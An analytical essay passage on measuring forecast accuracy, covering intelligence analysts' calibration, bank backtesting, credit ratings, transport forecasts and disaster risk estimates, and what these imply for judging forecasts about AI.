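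These scores are excellent, but a baseline of 0.240 is easy to beat. Analysts could word a forecast as something happening or not happening, and the wording affects the result. Suppose 100 forecasts concern possible coups that each have a 5% chance, with half worded "there will be a coup" and half "there will be no coup". About half the statements will come true, so someone who knows only that share and gives every statement a 50% chance scores 0.25. Someone who knows only that coups are rare gives 5% to the first kind of statement and 95% to the second. That person scores 0.0475 and, by the usual measure, explains 81% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts.

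The analysts probably knew far more than that person did, since their questions were more varied, but the 76% isn't proof of that. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a larger follow-up, provides better evidence. Forecasts highlighted in the reports as key judgements were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts between 5% and 95% discriminated better than near-certain ones. Both results count against the idea that the analysts did well because their topics were easy. Comparing the analysts with a forecaster who always predicts no change would test this more directly.

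### Underconfidence and its correction

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were on average about eight percentage points too close to 50%. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered most to policymakers, although people are usually more overconfident when a question is hard. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains this, because analysts have to defend each forecast to a manager and to sceptical officials, and a mistake has the most serious consequences on an important question. But the analysts gave few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply playing safe.

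A consistent bias is easy to correct afterwards. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

If a is 1, nothing changes, and larger values push forecasts further from 50%. Among the values tried, from 1 to 3, 2.2 worked best. It turns 60% into 71%, 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Because the formula leaves discrimination unchanged, this better calibration would improve the Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.060.

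The office used only nine probabilities, so Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding the corrected numbers to those nine. The gap was then 4.6 points, nearly as small as without rounding. But rounding turns every 90% into 100% and every 10% into 0%. This improves the average because most of the events at 10% didn't happen, but a client worried about rare disasters would lose the warnings it had paid for.

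A public data set of the same name, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists each forecast's probability, outcome, Brier score, difficulty and importance, along with the analyst's experience. The listed variables do not include the forecasts' wording, so outsiders can recalculate the office's scores without learning what it told the government. They still have to trust the coders' judgments about whether the forecast events happened.

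### The forecasts that nobody could score

The final score left out 801 of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts, mostly because their wording was too vague to yield a probability or a clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes checked whether these exclusions made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they included forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, counting each outcome as a quarter, a half or three quarters true, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they included forecasts with words such as "could" and treated them as 50%, the score was 0.097.

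The test with partial outcomes is lenient because a 90% forecast scores 0.16 if the outcome counts as half true, but 0.81 if the event did not happen. A harsher assumption is that all 801 missing forecasts were no better than a constant 50%, which scores 0.25. The overall score would then be about 0.135, still well below 0.240.

The follow-up examined 3,622 forecasts, but Mandel and Barnes could translate only 2,013 of them into probabilities. Those were again well calibrated, good at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, and underconfident. The other 1,609, or 44%, used language too imprecise to code, a larger share than in the first study. Even with each of these counted as a 50% forecast, the office's record was far better than guesswork.

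That is reassuring about this office, whose analysts had no reason to game a score, but a supplier whose contract depends on its score does. If an audit drops vague forecasts, the supplier can write "could" whenever it is unsure and be scored only on the questions it found easy. Counting every vague forecast as 50% removes most of this advantage. If the 2,013 coded forecasts had scored 0.074, as in the first study, this rule would have worsened the overall score to 0.152. A supplier that knew anything useful about the other 1,609 could then have improved its score by stating clear probabilities for them.

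*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews the three phases of the programme, which ran for about a decade. The forecasts were highly accurate whether or not the analysts had assigned numerical probabilities themselves. But they were substantially less accurate if clients relied on their own interpretations of the words used to express probability. The high scores therefore apply to what the analysts meant, and the officials who read the reports may have understood something less accurate.

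The same thing happened before the Bay of Pigs, when American planners privately agreed on a probability of about 30% and then wrote "a fair chance", according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by Friedman, Baker and colleagues. Friedman and colleagues also rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project into the categories that common verbal expressions allow. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so numbers carry information that words lose even when everyone agrees on what the words mean.

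### Scoring forecasts made only in words

Most clients have no internal version that states the probabilities as numbers. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a method for such cases in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. Several people read the document and estimate the probability it implies for each event, setting aside their own opinions. Other people, who see neither the document nor those estimates, research whether each event happened. The researchers average the readers' estimates for each event and score the averages as they would any numerical forecast.

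They tried this on 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates, which are the most authoritative reports of the US intelligence agencies. These forecasts come from the 2007 estimate on Iraq and cover the period to mid-2009:

| Forecast | Readers' probabilities | Did it happen? |
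|---|---|---|
| Syria will give a safe haven to exiled Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | yes, yes |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq | 80%, 85%, no answer | no, don't know |
| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | yes, no |

The estimate said only that Turkey was "determined" to eliminate the safe haven. Readers couldn't agree on what that implied, and the outcome judges couldn't agree on whether it had happened. A forecast this vague can't be right or wrong, and the disagreement shows how little it told the client.

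Most forecasts were clearer than that. The documents contained 237 forecast events, and the probabilities readers assigned to them correlated fairly well with each other. When two judges both gave an outcome, they agreed 79% of the time, which implies that each was right about 88% of the time if their errors were independent. Of the 237 events, 187 had a usable outcome. The probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average, which is reasonable calibration.

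Discrimination was poor, and the readers gave an average probability of 52% even to events that didn't happen. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to how analysts choose what to include. A short document for busy officials omits the obvious and mostly describes what analysts expect to happen, so 61% of the forecasts fell between 70% and 90%. A forecaster who makes 100 good forecasts but shows the client only the ten nearest 75% will seem unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. This is a good reason to score everything analysts write down, as the Canadians did, and not just the summary.

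Readers who know how events turned out may read more confidence into the correct forecasts. For three of the Stratfor documents, however, readers assigned probabilities at the start of the forecast period. Those forecasts were about as well calibrated as the ones readers interpreted years later, and they were better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

### American reports against an internal market

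Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used the same method to compare 41 classified US intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Each report represented the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies. The market ran on a secure network, where thousands of intelligence staff could trade shares in future events for points, and the price of a share served as the market's probability for that event. The researchers turned statements in the reports into 99 questions for the market, and five experienced analysts read the reports and inferred the probabilities they implied.

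The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for those inferred from the reports. The market's lead was smallest when its forecasts came longest after the reports, so traders' access to more recent news doesn't seem to explain the result.

Neither side did well in absolute terms. Readers thought the reports gave 24 events a chance of around 70%, but only eight happened. The market put 15 events at around 70%, and only four happened. The way the researchers wrote the questions may partly explain this. In their made-up example, a report describes a growing risk of "widespread internal violence", and the market question asks whether a clash between two groups will kill at least 100 of their members within a week. The clash is a much narrower event, so a reader who applies the report's level of alarm to it will give too high a probability.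 But 28 of the questions kept the reports' vague wording, and the readers' inferences were no more accurate on those.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the contest didn't measure the reports at all. Before reading each report, the five readers had given their own probability for the event. Mandel found that these personal forecasts correlated at 0.52 with what the readers then claimed to find in the report. The readers who forecast best themselves also inferred the most accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. In his view, Stastny and Lehner had really compared the market with five analysts outside it. He also calculated Brier scores that the original paper had left out:

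| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' inference from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers had done about as well as the market. After reading the reports, they did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance.

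Mandel's correlation of 0.52 is weaker evidence than it seems that readers' personal views affected their interpretations. Well-informed people tend to agree about a country, so readers' opinions would correlate with the reports' real forecasts even if they interpreted every report perfectly. Stastny and Lehner's own check avoids this problem by comparing readers of the same report. A reader's personal forecast and inferred probability fell on the same side of the group's average inference 61% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%, so personal views had a modest effect.

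If the inferences merely reflected the readers' own forecasts, it is also hard to explain why they were so much worse than those forecasts. Mandel thinks the difficulty of the task added noise, which is plausible, since the inferences differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader. We can't tell from the experiment whether the reports' authors were poor forecasters or good forecasters who wrote unclearly, but the practical result is much the same for a client who has only the report.

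Mandel proposes a fairer test in which analysts, working in their usual way, and traders in the market answer the same questions directly. Nobody would then have to guess what the analysts' reports meant. Another difference he points out would remain, because traders choose which questions to answer and when, while analysts answer the questions policymakers ask. People who choose to bet on a question probably know more about it.

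### Why agencies don't keep score

Mandel and Irwin note that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons: analysts seldom use numbers, nobody records the outcomes, researchers only recently offered clear guidance on how to measure accuracy, and some officials may fear the results.

Analysts also object to scoring on principle. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010) lists the objections that Lehner, Michelson and Adelman heard most often. Some analysts say that scoring is impossible because forecasts are uncertain, outcomes are disputed, and a government that acts on a warning may prevent the event. Others say it is undesirable because good analysis gives policymakers understanding and options, a useful warning has to come before anyone can be confident in it, and a sound analysis can still produce a wrong forecast.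 Most would prefer a critical review, in which experts re-examine a piece of work and draw lessons from it.

Critical review is the right tool for studying a single failure. If analysts write that a peace process will almost certainly collapse and it succeeds, a Brier score won't show why they were wrong. But reviewers have to reconstruct from memory what they and their colleagues believed. Tetlock found that his experts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what happened than they had been. A reviewer with the same bias will miss some mistakes. A review also can't show policymakers how often events that analysts call "likely" happen.

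The objection about early warning mostly disappears once analysts state probabilities, because an early warning can carry a low probability. Warnings that prevent what they predict are a harder problem. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in ten documents they had scored, because the forecasts were reasonably calibrated. That is weak evidence, since prevented events could be hiding an initial tendency to understate risks. They suggest a better, practical approach, which is to have independent judges sort the forecasts by whether they influenced policy and then compare the groups.

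Their paper also shows why data is worth collecting. They had expected analysts to greatly overestimate their accuracy, but reported results that contradicted this.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) answer the other common objections in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Some scholars argue that every intelligence question is unique, so no pattern across them means anything. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that agencies rely on judgement because they can't look up the frequency of a unique event, and a score tests that judgement. They also think agencies could start scoring without changing how analysts write, by treating the seven standard American terms for likelihood as evenly spaced. "Very unlikely" would then mean about 21%. In Barnes's division it meant 10%, so an auditor has to learn each office's vocabulary before scoring its forecasts.

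A former official estimated that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that four people who each checked one judgement a day would keep up. With weekends off, it would take closer to five people, which is still a tiny expense for an intelligence service.

The American agencies evaluate their work mainly by standards of process, such as objectivity, sourcing and logical argument. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Tetlock and Mellers, who call this a "massive institutional bet" that good procedure produces accurate forecasts. An agency that doesn't score its forecasts can't find out whether this is true. It also can't protect a good analyst who was unlucky once on a prominent question, or show Congress that a surprise such as the Arab Spring was an exception.

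### Overconfident officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that people who work in national security tend to be overconfident, although the Canadian results might suggest that they are naturally cautious. Friedman collected over 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending advanced courses, who came from more than forty NATO members and partners. Most of the judgements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

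When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They were also too ready to believe whatever the question suggested. For example, half of them judged the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half judged the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs of questions added up to 110%.

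Friedman gave a random group of officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. That group's average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). The explanation helped, but the officials who received it still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

Friedman stresses that the surveys measured quick intuitions. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had a manager who could challenge them. Any of these differences could explain why one group was overconfident and the other underconfident, but nobody has tested which matters. Other offices have had different results. Friedman describes a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

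A client therefore can't rely on a correction worked out for another organisation's forecasts. The Canadian formula would raise the officials' 90% to 99%, when the right figure was 57%. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own records before making their forecasts more extreme.

### What carries over to AI

Barnes's division had advantages that hardly any buyer of AI foresight has. Its 15 analysts produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year for the same client and on the same region, and most of these forecasts were about the next twelve months.

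If events that a supplier puts at 80% happen only 60% of the time, a client needs about 36 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence at the usual 5% significance level. A company that buys one AI report a year, with five forecasts at around 80% in each, would need about seven years to collect that many.

Forecasts about AI also tend to fail together. If progress suddenly speeds up, a supplier who expected steady growth may be wrong about benchmarks, investment, job losses and cyberattacks all at once. Thirty forecasts whose errors correlate at just 0.2 give the client about as much information on the supplier's average error as four or five independent ones. Middle East analysts face this problem too, as the Arab Spring showed, but they also forecast many elections and disputes that are largely unrelated.

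Definitions are also less stable in AI. The Canadian coders found about a fifth of the numerical forecasts too ambiguous to judge, even though wars and elections have fairly settled meanings. Judging a forecast that AI will "match a junior engineer" by 2028 depends on which engineer, which tasks and how much human help, and developers may have changed the product beyond recognition by then.

The clients also differ in their power over events. Canada's government could do little to start or stop a war in the Middle East, so its analysts' forecasts rarely changed the outcome. An AI developer can act on a warning about its own model, so the Canadian analysts' good calibration is no evidence that forecasts for a developer would be well calibrated.

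The Canadian scores also cover only forecasts that look about a year ahead, while clients often want to know about AI in 2030. A supplier could build a record on short-run questions, such as which models developers will release next quarter or whether a legislature will pass a bill. That record would help the client spot overconfidence and a poor ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, but the client would still have to guess whether the supplier's skill extends to forecasts five years ahead.

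The easiest practice to copy is writing down the probabilities. Barnes's analysts took only a moment to write "9/10" beside a sentence in a draft, and the client never had to see it. Lehner's readers had no such notes, so years later they had to infer what probability "determined" meant, and they estimated 30%, 50% and 70%.

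## Private forecasts that regulators and courts already check

Barnes's division kept score because its manager chose to, but large banks are required to. A bank that uses its own model to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses must forecast those losses every day, and its supervisor counts how often the real losses were worse. Outsiders rarely see the details. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied the daily forecasts of five large US banks but rescaled the dollar amounts and withheld exact dates for confidentiality.

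### The traffic-light test for banks

Banks call the forecast "value at risk". The version that supervisors check is the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If a bank forecasts $50 million on Monday evening and loses $60 million on Tuesday, that is a breach. Because traders buy and sell all day, banks also calculate a hypothetical loss, which is what Monday's portfolio would have lost on Tuesday if nobody had changed it.

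This comparison of past forecasts with outcomes is called backtesting. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, first set the rules for it in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 breaches on average. Supervisors treat up to four breaches as green, five to nine as yellow and ten or more as red.

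If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. For zero to four breaches this gives 8.1% + 20.5% + 25.7% + 21.5% + 13.4% = 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in any year. For a model that really covers only 98% of days, 0.02 and 0.98 replace 0.01 and 0.99. The same sum is then 43.9%, so a model that fails twice as often as it should still looks fine almost half the time. The probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* give the full picture:

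| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee chose three zones because, as it admitted in 1996, no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also penalizing many good ones. A bank in the yellow zone has to show that its model is sound. It documents and explains every breach, and the causes range from bad luck to calculation errors in its software.

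The penalty for too many breaches is a higher capital requirement. Under the 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its value at risk by 3 to get its capital requirement. Five breaches raised the multiplier to 3.4, and ten raised it to 4. The increase to 3.4 corrects for a value at risk that was set too low. Five breaches in 250 days suggest 98% coverage instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal curve, a bank has to raise its value at risk by about 13% to reach 99%, and 3 × 1.13 is about 3.4.

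That correction doesn't quite remove the reward for understating risk. Using the table's probabilities, a bank with 98% coverage would face an average multiplier of 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an accurate bank. But the first bank applies its multiplier to a figure 12% too low, so it ends up with about 4% less capital than the accurate bank. The supervisor's power to investigate or ban the model is probably the stronger deterrent.

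### The current rule

The current international standard keeps the 250 days and the same zones, though the yellow zone is now called "amber". The biggest change is that capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, estimated for a period of market stress. It replaced value at risk because value at risk doesn't show how bad the losses beyond it could be. Supervisors still test the model by counting breaches of the 99% value at risk. The multiplier now starts at 1.5 and rises to 2.

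According to the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* chapter on backtesting, banks now count breaches separately for actual and hypothetical losses, and the higher count decides the zone. A day with missing data counts as a breach, so a bank can't improve its record by omitting data for bad days. An individual trading desk with more than 12 breaches in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to use the regulator's standard formula instead of its own model. The 12-breach limit is lenient, since a desk whose 99% figures really cover only 95% of days would stay within it about half the time.

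Desks must also pass an attribution test, which checks whether the risk model's daily profits and losses match those from the bank's own valuation systems. The test assesses the model's inputs and simplifications, so a desk can fail it without making a bad forecast. The European Commission observed in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) that desks had struggled to pass even where the model may not have been at fault, so it proposed using the test only for monitoring until the end of 2029. Invezz's *EU extends timeline for trading risk capital framework by three years* (2026) reports that the measure takes effect unless the European Parliament or member states veto it within six months.

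Canada and Japan already apply the standard, and the UK plans to start using the part on banks' own models in 2028. American regulators proposed a switch to expected shortfall in March 2026 (Orrick, 2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its new capital rules.

### How the banks' forecasts did

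O'Brien and Szerszen studied five banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. Over the whole period, four of the five breached their figures at a rate not significantly different from 1%, which would have satisfied a client who looked only at the average. But almost all the breaches came during the crisis, when they were bunched together. The banks' figures were roughly twice as large as they needed to be before the crisis and too small during it.

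A simple statistical model that used only each bank's past profits and losses and reacted quickly to recent swings was more accurate in both periods. The banks' own models, however, were better at predicting how much profits would vary from day to day. The later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the banks had become overcautious again after the crisis.

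Banks' forecasts before the crisis looked more cautious than they were because banks counted fee income in their daily results, which hid some trading losses. The test itself may explain some of the remaining caution, since supervisors punish breaches directly, while excessive caution only ties up capital. A similar rule for AI would probably push developers to overstate their risks. Regulators may want that, but the forecasts would be less informative.

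The market crash of March 2020 raised the harder question of when to excuse a miss. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the largest US banks averaged 6.3 breaches each in the first quarter alone. Under the rules, this would have raised capital requirements across the industry by $3.3 billion, or 9%, just when regulators wanted banks to keep lending. The regulators first froze the multipliers and later struck out every breach between 6 and 27 March. The UK regulator also gave temporary relief, announced on 30 March in the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020).

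Abboud and colleagues had a good reason for thinking that the models weren't to blame, although it is awkward to excuse a forecast of extreme losses on the grounds that the losses were extreme. They ran several standard models on a simple mix of shares and bonds, and even the best had six breaches over the same months. A supplier of AI forecasts will also be tempted to call every surprise unforeseeable. A client can check such a claim the same way, by seeing whether a simple baseline forecast missed the surprise too.

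### Credit ratings and the client who pays

Rating agencies use letter grades to forecast whether borrowers will repay their debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so the agency's customer wants a high grade. Before 2008 the agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage bonds, and the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed them for helping to cause the recession that followed, according to Carrier Management (2013).

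The remedy was largely disclosure. Under rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, each registered rating agency publishes what became of its ratings after one, three and ten years, including the share of each grade that ended in default. *Rule 17g-1 and Form NRSO Supporting Statement (Final)* explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, set a standard format so that investors could compare agencies. The format also covers withdrawn ratings. Otherwise, an agency could improve its record by dropping borrowers shortly before they failed.

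These tables test discrimination, meaning whether borrowers with lower grades default more often. They are a weaker test of calibration, because the agency doesn't commit to a particular probability when it assigns a letter grade. They also need many borrowers in each grade to be informative. One table in the *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) from Egan-Jones, a small agency, includes one borrower rated AAA and two rated AA+. If none of the three defaults, we learn little about how accurate those ratings were.

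Rating agencies face no automatic penalty for a poor record, whereas banks do for breaches. The SEC examines the agencies every year and publishes its main findings, but the law bars it from regulating their methods, according to its *Credit Rating Agencies*. Investors could punish an inaccurate agency by ignoring its ratings, but the larger agencies' share of all ratings fell only from 98.8% at the end of 2007 to 96.5% at the end of 2012, despite the industry's worst failure. The agencies also have to review past ratings for bias when an analyst leaves. An official observed that the many such reviews in 2013 led to no revised ratings (Posner 2014). The ratings may have been sound, but the agencies were reviewing their own work.

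So disclosure made it easier to see how ratings had performed, but the borrower still chose and paid the forecaster. This seems to matter most where ratings are confidential. American insurers held about $350 billion of private loans and similar investments with "private letter" ratings at the end of 2023. The association of US insurance regulators studied these ratings and found that smaller agencies' confidential grades were notably higher on average than its own, according to a press report in a consultation response published by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research "statistically unsound" and accused its larger rival Fitch of promoting it to win business. The study compared one set of opinions with another, so it doesn't prove that the higher grades were wrong. Testing that would require counting defaults over several years.

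### Traffic forecasts, in the data and in court

The best-known evidence on paid forecasters comes from transport. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast with actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. On average, rail lines attracted about half the passengers forecast. Road forecasts were often badly wrong too, some too high and others too low, and actual traffic averaged about 10% more than forecast. Forecasts hadn't improved over 30 years.

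Flyvbjerg argues that honest errors would fall on both sides of the actual figure and shrink as forecasters learned. When errors consistently favor a project's promoters, he suspects that forecasters are skewing their numbers to get the project approved. The difference between road and rail gives his argument some support, since rail promoters often need a high forecast to win public money. Toll roads also fit the pattern. Robert Bain (2009), in *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts*, found that traffic on more than 100 of them averaged about 23% below the forecast.

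But Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) develop an innocent explanation in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. Researchers can compare forecasts with actual traffic only for projects that were built, and a project is more likely to be built if its forecast is too high. Suppose four teams bid for a tunnel that will carry 50,000 vehicles a day. Each makes an honest forecast with a typical error of 10,000, and the team with the highest forecast wins because it can offer the most money. The winning forecast will average about 60,000, even though nobody lied. The losing bids could help separate the two explanations, because if all four forecasts tend to be too high, selection can't fully explain the error. But bidders have good reason to keep those forecasts private.

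The two explanations differ on whether anybody deserves punishment, but for a client they lead to the same correction, which is to lower the forecast by the average error on similar past projects.

Investors in the operator of Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel sued the engineering company AECOM over its traffic forecasts, which they had seen when they bought their shares. AECOM had forecast about 60,000 vehicles a day when the tunnel opened in March 2010, rising to about 100,000 after 18 months. Once tolls began, fewer than 30,000 vehicles a day used the tunnel. The operator collapsed in February 2011 with debts of about A$1.3 billion, and its receivers also sued AECOM. In 2015, AECOM agreed to pay about A$280 million to settle the two cases.

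That is a far heavier penalty than any rating agency faces for a bad table, but the dispute was over the forecasters' process rather than the accuracy of their forecasts. Under Australian law, a statement about the future can be misleading if the person who made it had no reasonable grounds for it. The lawsuits began because traffic fell short of the forecasts, but the parties argued about methods, assumptions and what the forecasters knew. They settled, so no judge ruled on whether the forecasts had reasonable grounds.

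Litigation can force a forecaster to hand over working papers that it would never publish, but it has serious drawbacks as a check on accuracy. People sue only after they have lost a lot of money, and only over forecasts that were too optimistic, since nobody sues over a road that is busier than forecast. A forecaster that fears a lawsuit may also add more disclaimers instead of forecasting better.

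### Reactors, Shuttles and estimates of disaster

Bank supervisors do not rely on backtesting when the losses are rare enough. Banks also model the risk that borrowers will default, and must estimate a loss with only a 0.1% chance of being exceeded within a year. If the model is accurate, losses will exceed that estimate on average once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* chapter on capital requirements states that robust direct validation "will not be possible" and asks for indirect methods, such as stress tests and scenario analysis. It also requires tests that go beyond the historical record.

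Nuclear engineers have faced this problem for longer. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt. It used tree diagrams to map the component failures and human errors that could lead to an accident, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Its central estimate was one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

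By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, that would produce an average of 0.7 accidents, with about a 4% chance of three or more. There had been at least three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The worldwide record suggests the estimate was too low, but the study covered American reactors of the 1970s, and Chernobyl's design was very different. American reactors have had one such accident in over 4,000 reactor-years, and the study's rate gives about a one in five chance of at least one in that time. Whether the estimate failed therefore depends on which reactors are counted, and people tend to decide that after they know what result each choice gives.

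For rare disasters, examining a forecast's reasoning can reveal more than the outcomes do. In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study greatly understated its own uncertainty, though the panel couldn't tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The US nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. The study had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk, and both contributed to that accident.

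The Space Shuttle is a cleaner test because people within one organisation gave very different estimates of the same risk. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in an appendix to the official inquiry that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000.

The Shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers by a ratio of only about 1.3. After the loss on the 25th flight, the record favoured the engineers by a ratio of nearly 800. The safe flights had provided almost no evidence for the managers' lower estimate of the risk, although each one must have made it feel more believable.

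By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. That record still doesn't distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 50, because the chance of exactly two losses is 24% in the first case and 25% in the second. The risk also fell over time, from around 1 in 10 for the earliest flights to 1 in 90 for the last ones, according to a later NASA reconstruction, so even the engineers may have been too optimistic at the start.

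Estimates of AI catastrophe are harder to check than either of these. A client can learn from the Shuttle to distrust very low risk figures when the people closest to the work give much higher ones. But Feynman could make that comparison only because there had been a disaster and NASA was still able to investigate it.

### Which of these conditions AI foresight meets

Bank backtesting works as well as it does because a bank produces about 250 outcomes a year. Some forecasts about AI could come close to that. Each week, a developer could forecast how many accounts it will ban for attempted cyberattacks, or how often its model will break a rule in a standard set of tests. Forecasts about the effects of a new model, or the year AI will reach some level of ability, produce far fewer outcomes. A developer that gave one 99% range a week would need almost five years to collect as many results as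 a bank gets in one.

Agreeing on what to measure is a bigger obstacle. Trading losses are measured in money and tunnel traffic in vehicles, but AI has few measures as settled as these. Rating agencies had a similar, smaller problem until the SEC imposed a common format, so a regulator could probably solve part of this one by choosing definitions, even imperfect ones.

The hypothetical loss used to check banks' forecasts suggests a partial way to check forecasts that change what they predict. Supervisors also compare Monday's forecast with what Monday's portfolio would have lost on Tuesday if left unchanged, so a bank can't blame Tuesday's trading for a bad forecast. A developer could likewise keep a copy of the model and safeguards that its assessors examined, and later run new attacks against it. The results would show whether the forecast was right about that system, even if the company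 had since acted on the warning. This works for risks that a test can reproduce, such as whether attackers can get past a filter, but it can't show how many criminals would have tried.

The remaining condition is that someone has the power to see the forecasts and act on them. Supervisors can demand a bank's daily figures and raise its capital requirement, while most clients for AI foresight can only decline to buy again. EU law allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. But a regulator with access still needs forecasts that are specific enough to score. AECOM's were unusually good for this because anyone could check them by counting the cars.

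## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Several groups have published AI forecasts specific enough to score. Enough of these forecasts have reached their deadlines to show what accuracy a client could reasonably ask of a private forecast.

The largest test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 people. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, who have top records from earlier tournaments. By September 2025, 38 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups gave these probabilities to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

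| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts get a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters get 0.82, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

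Four results are a small sample, and all of them stem from the rapid improvement of language models. If the questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results are really one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3, which is weak evidence that the experts knew more.

Climate experts, by contrast, overestimated progress in their own field. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate.

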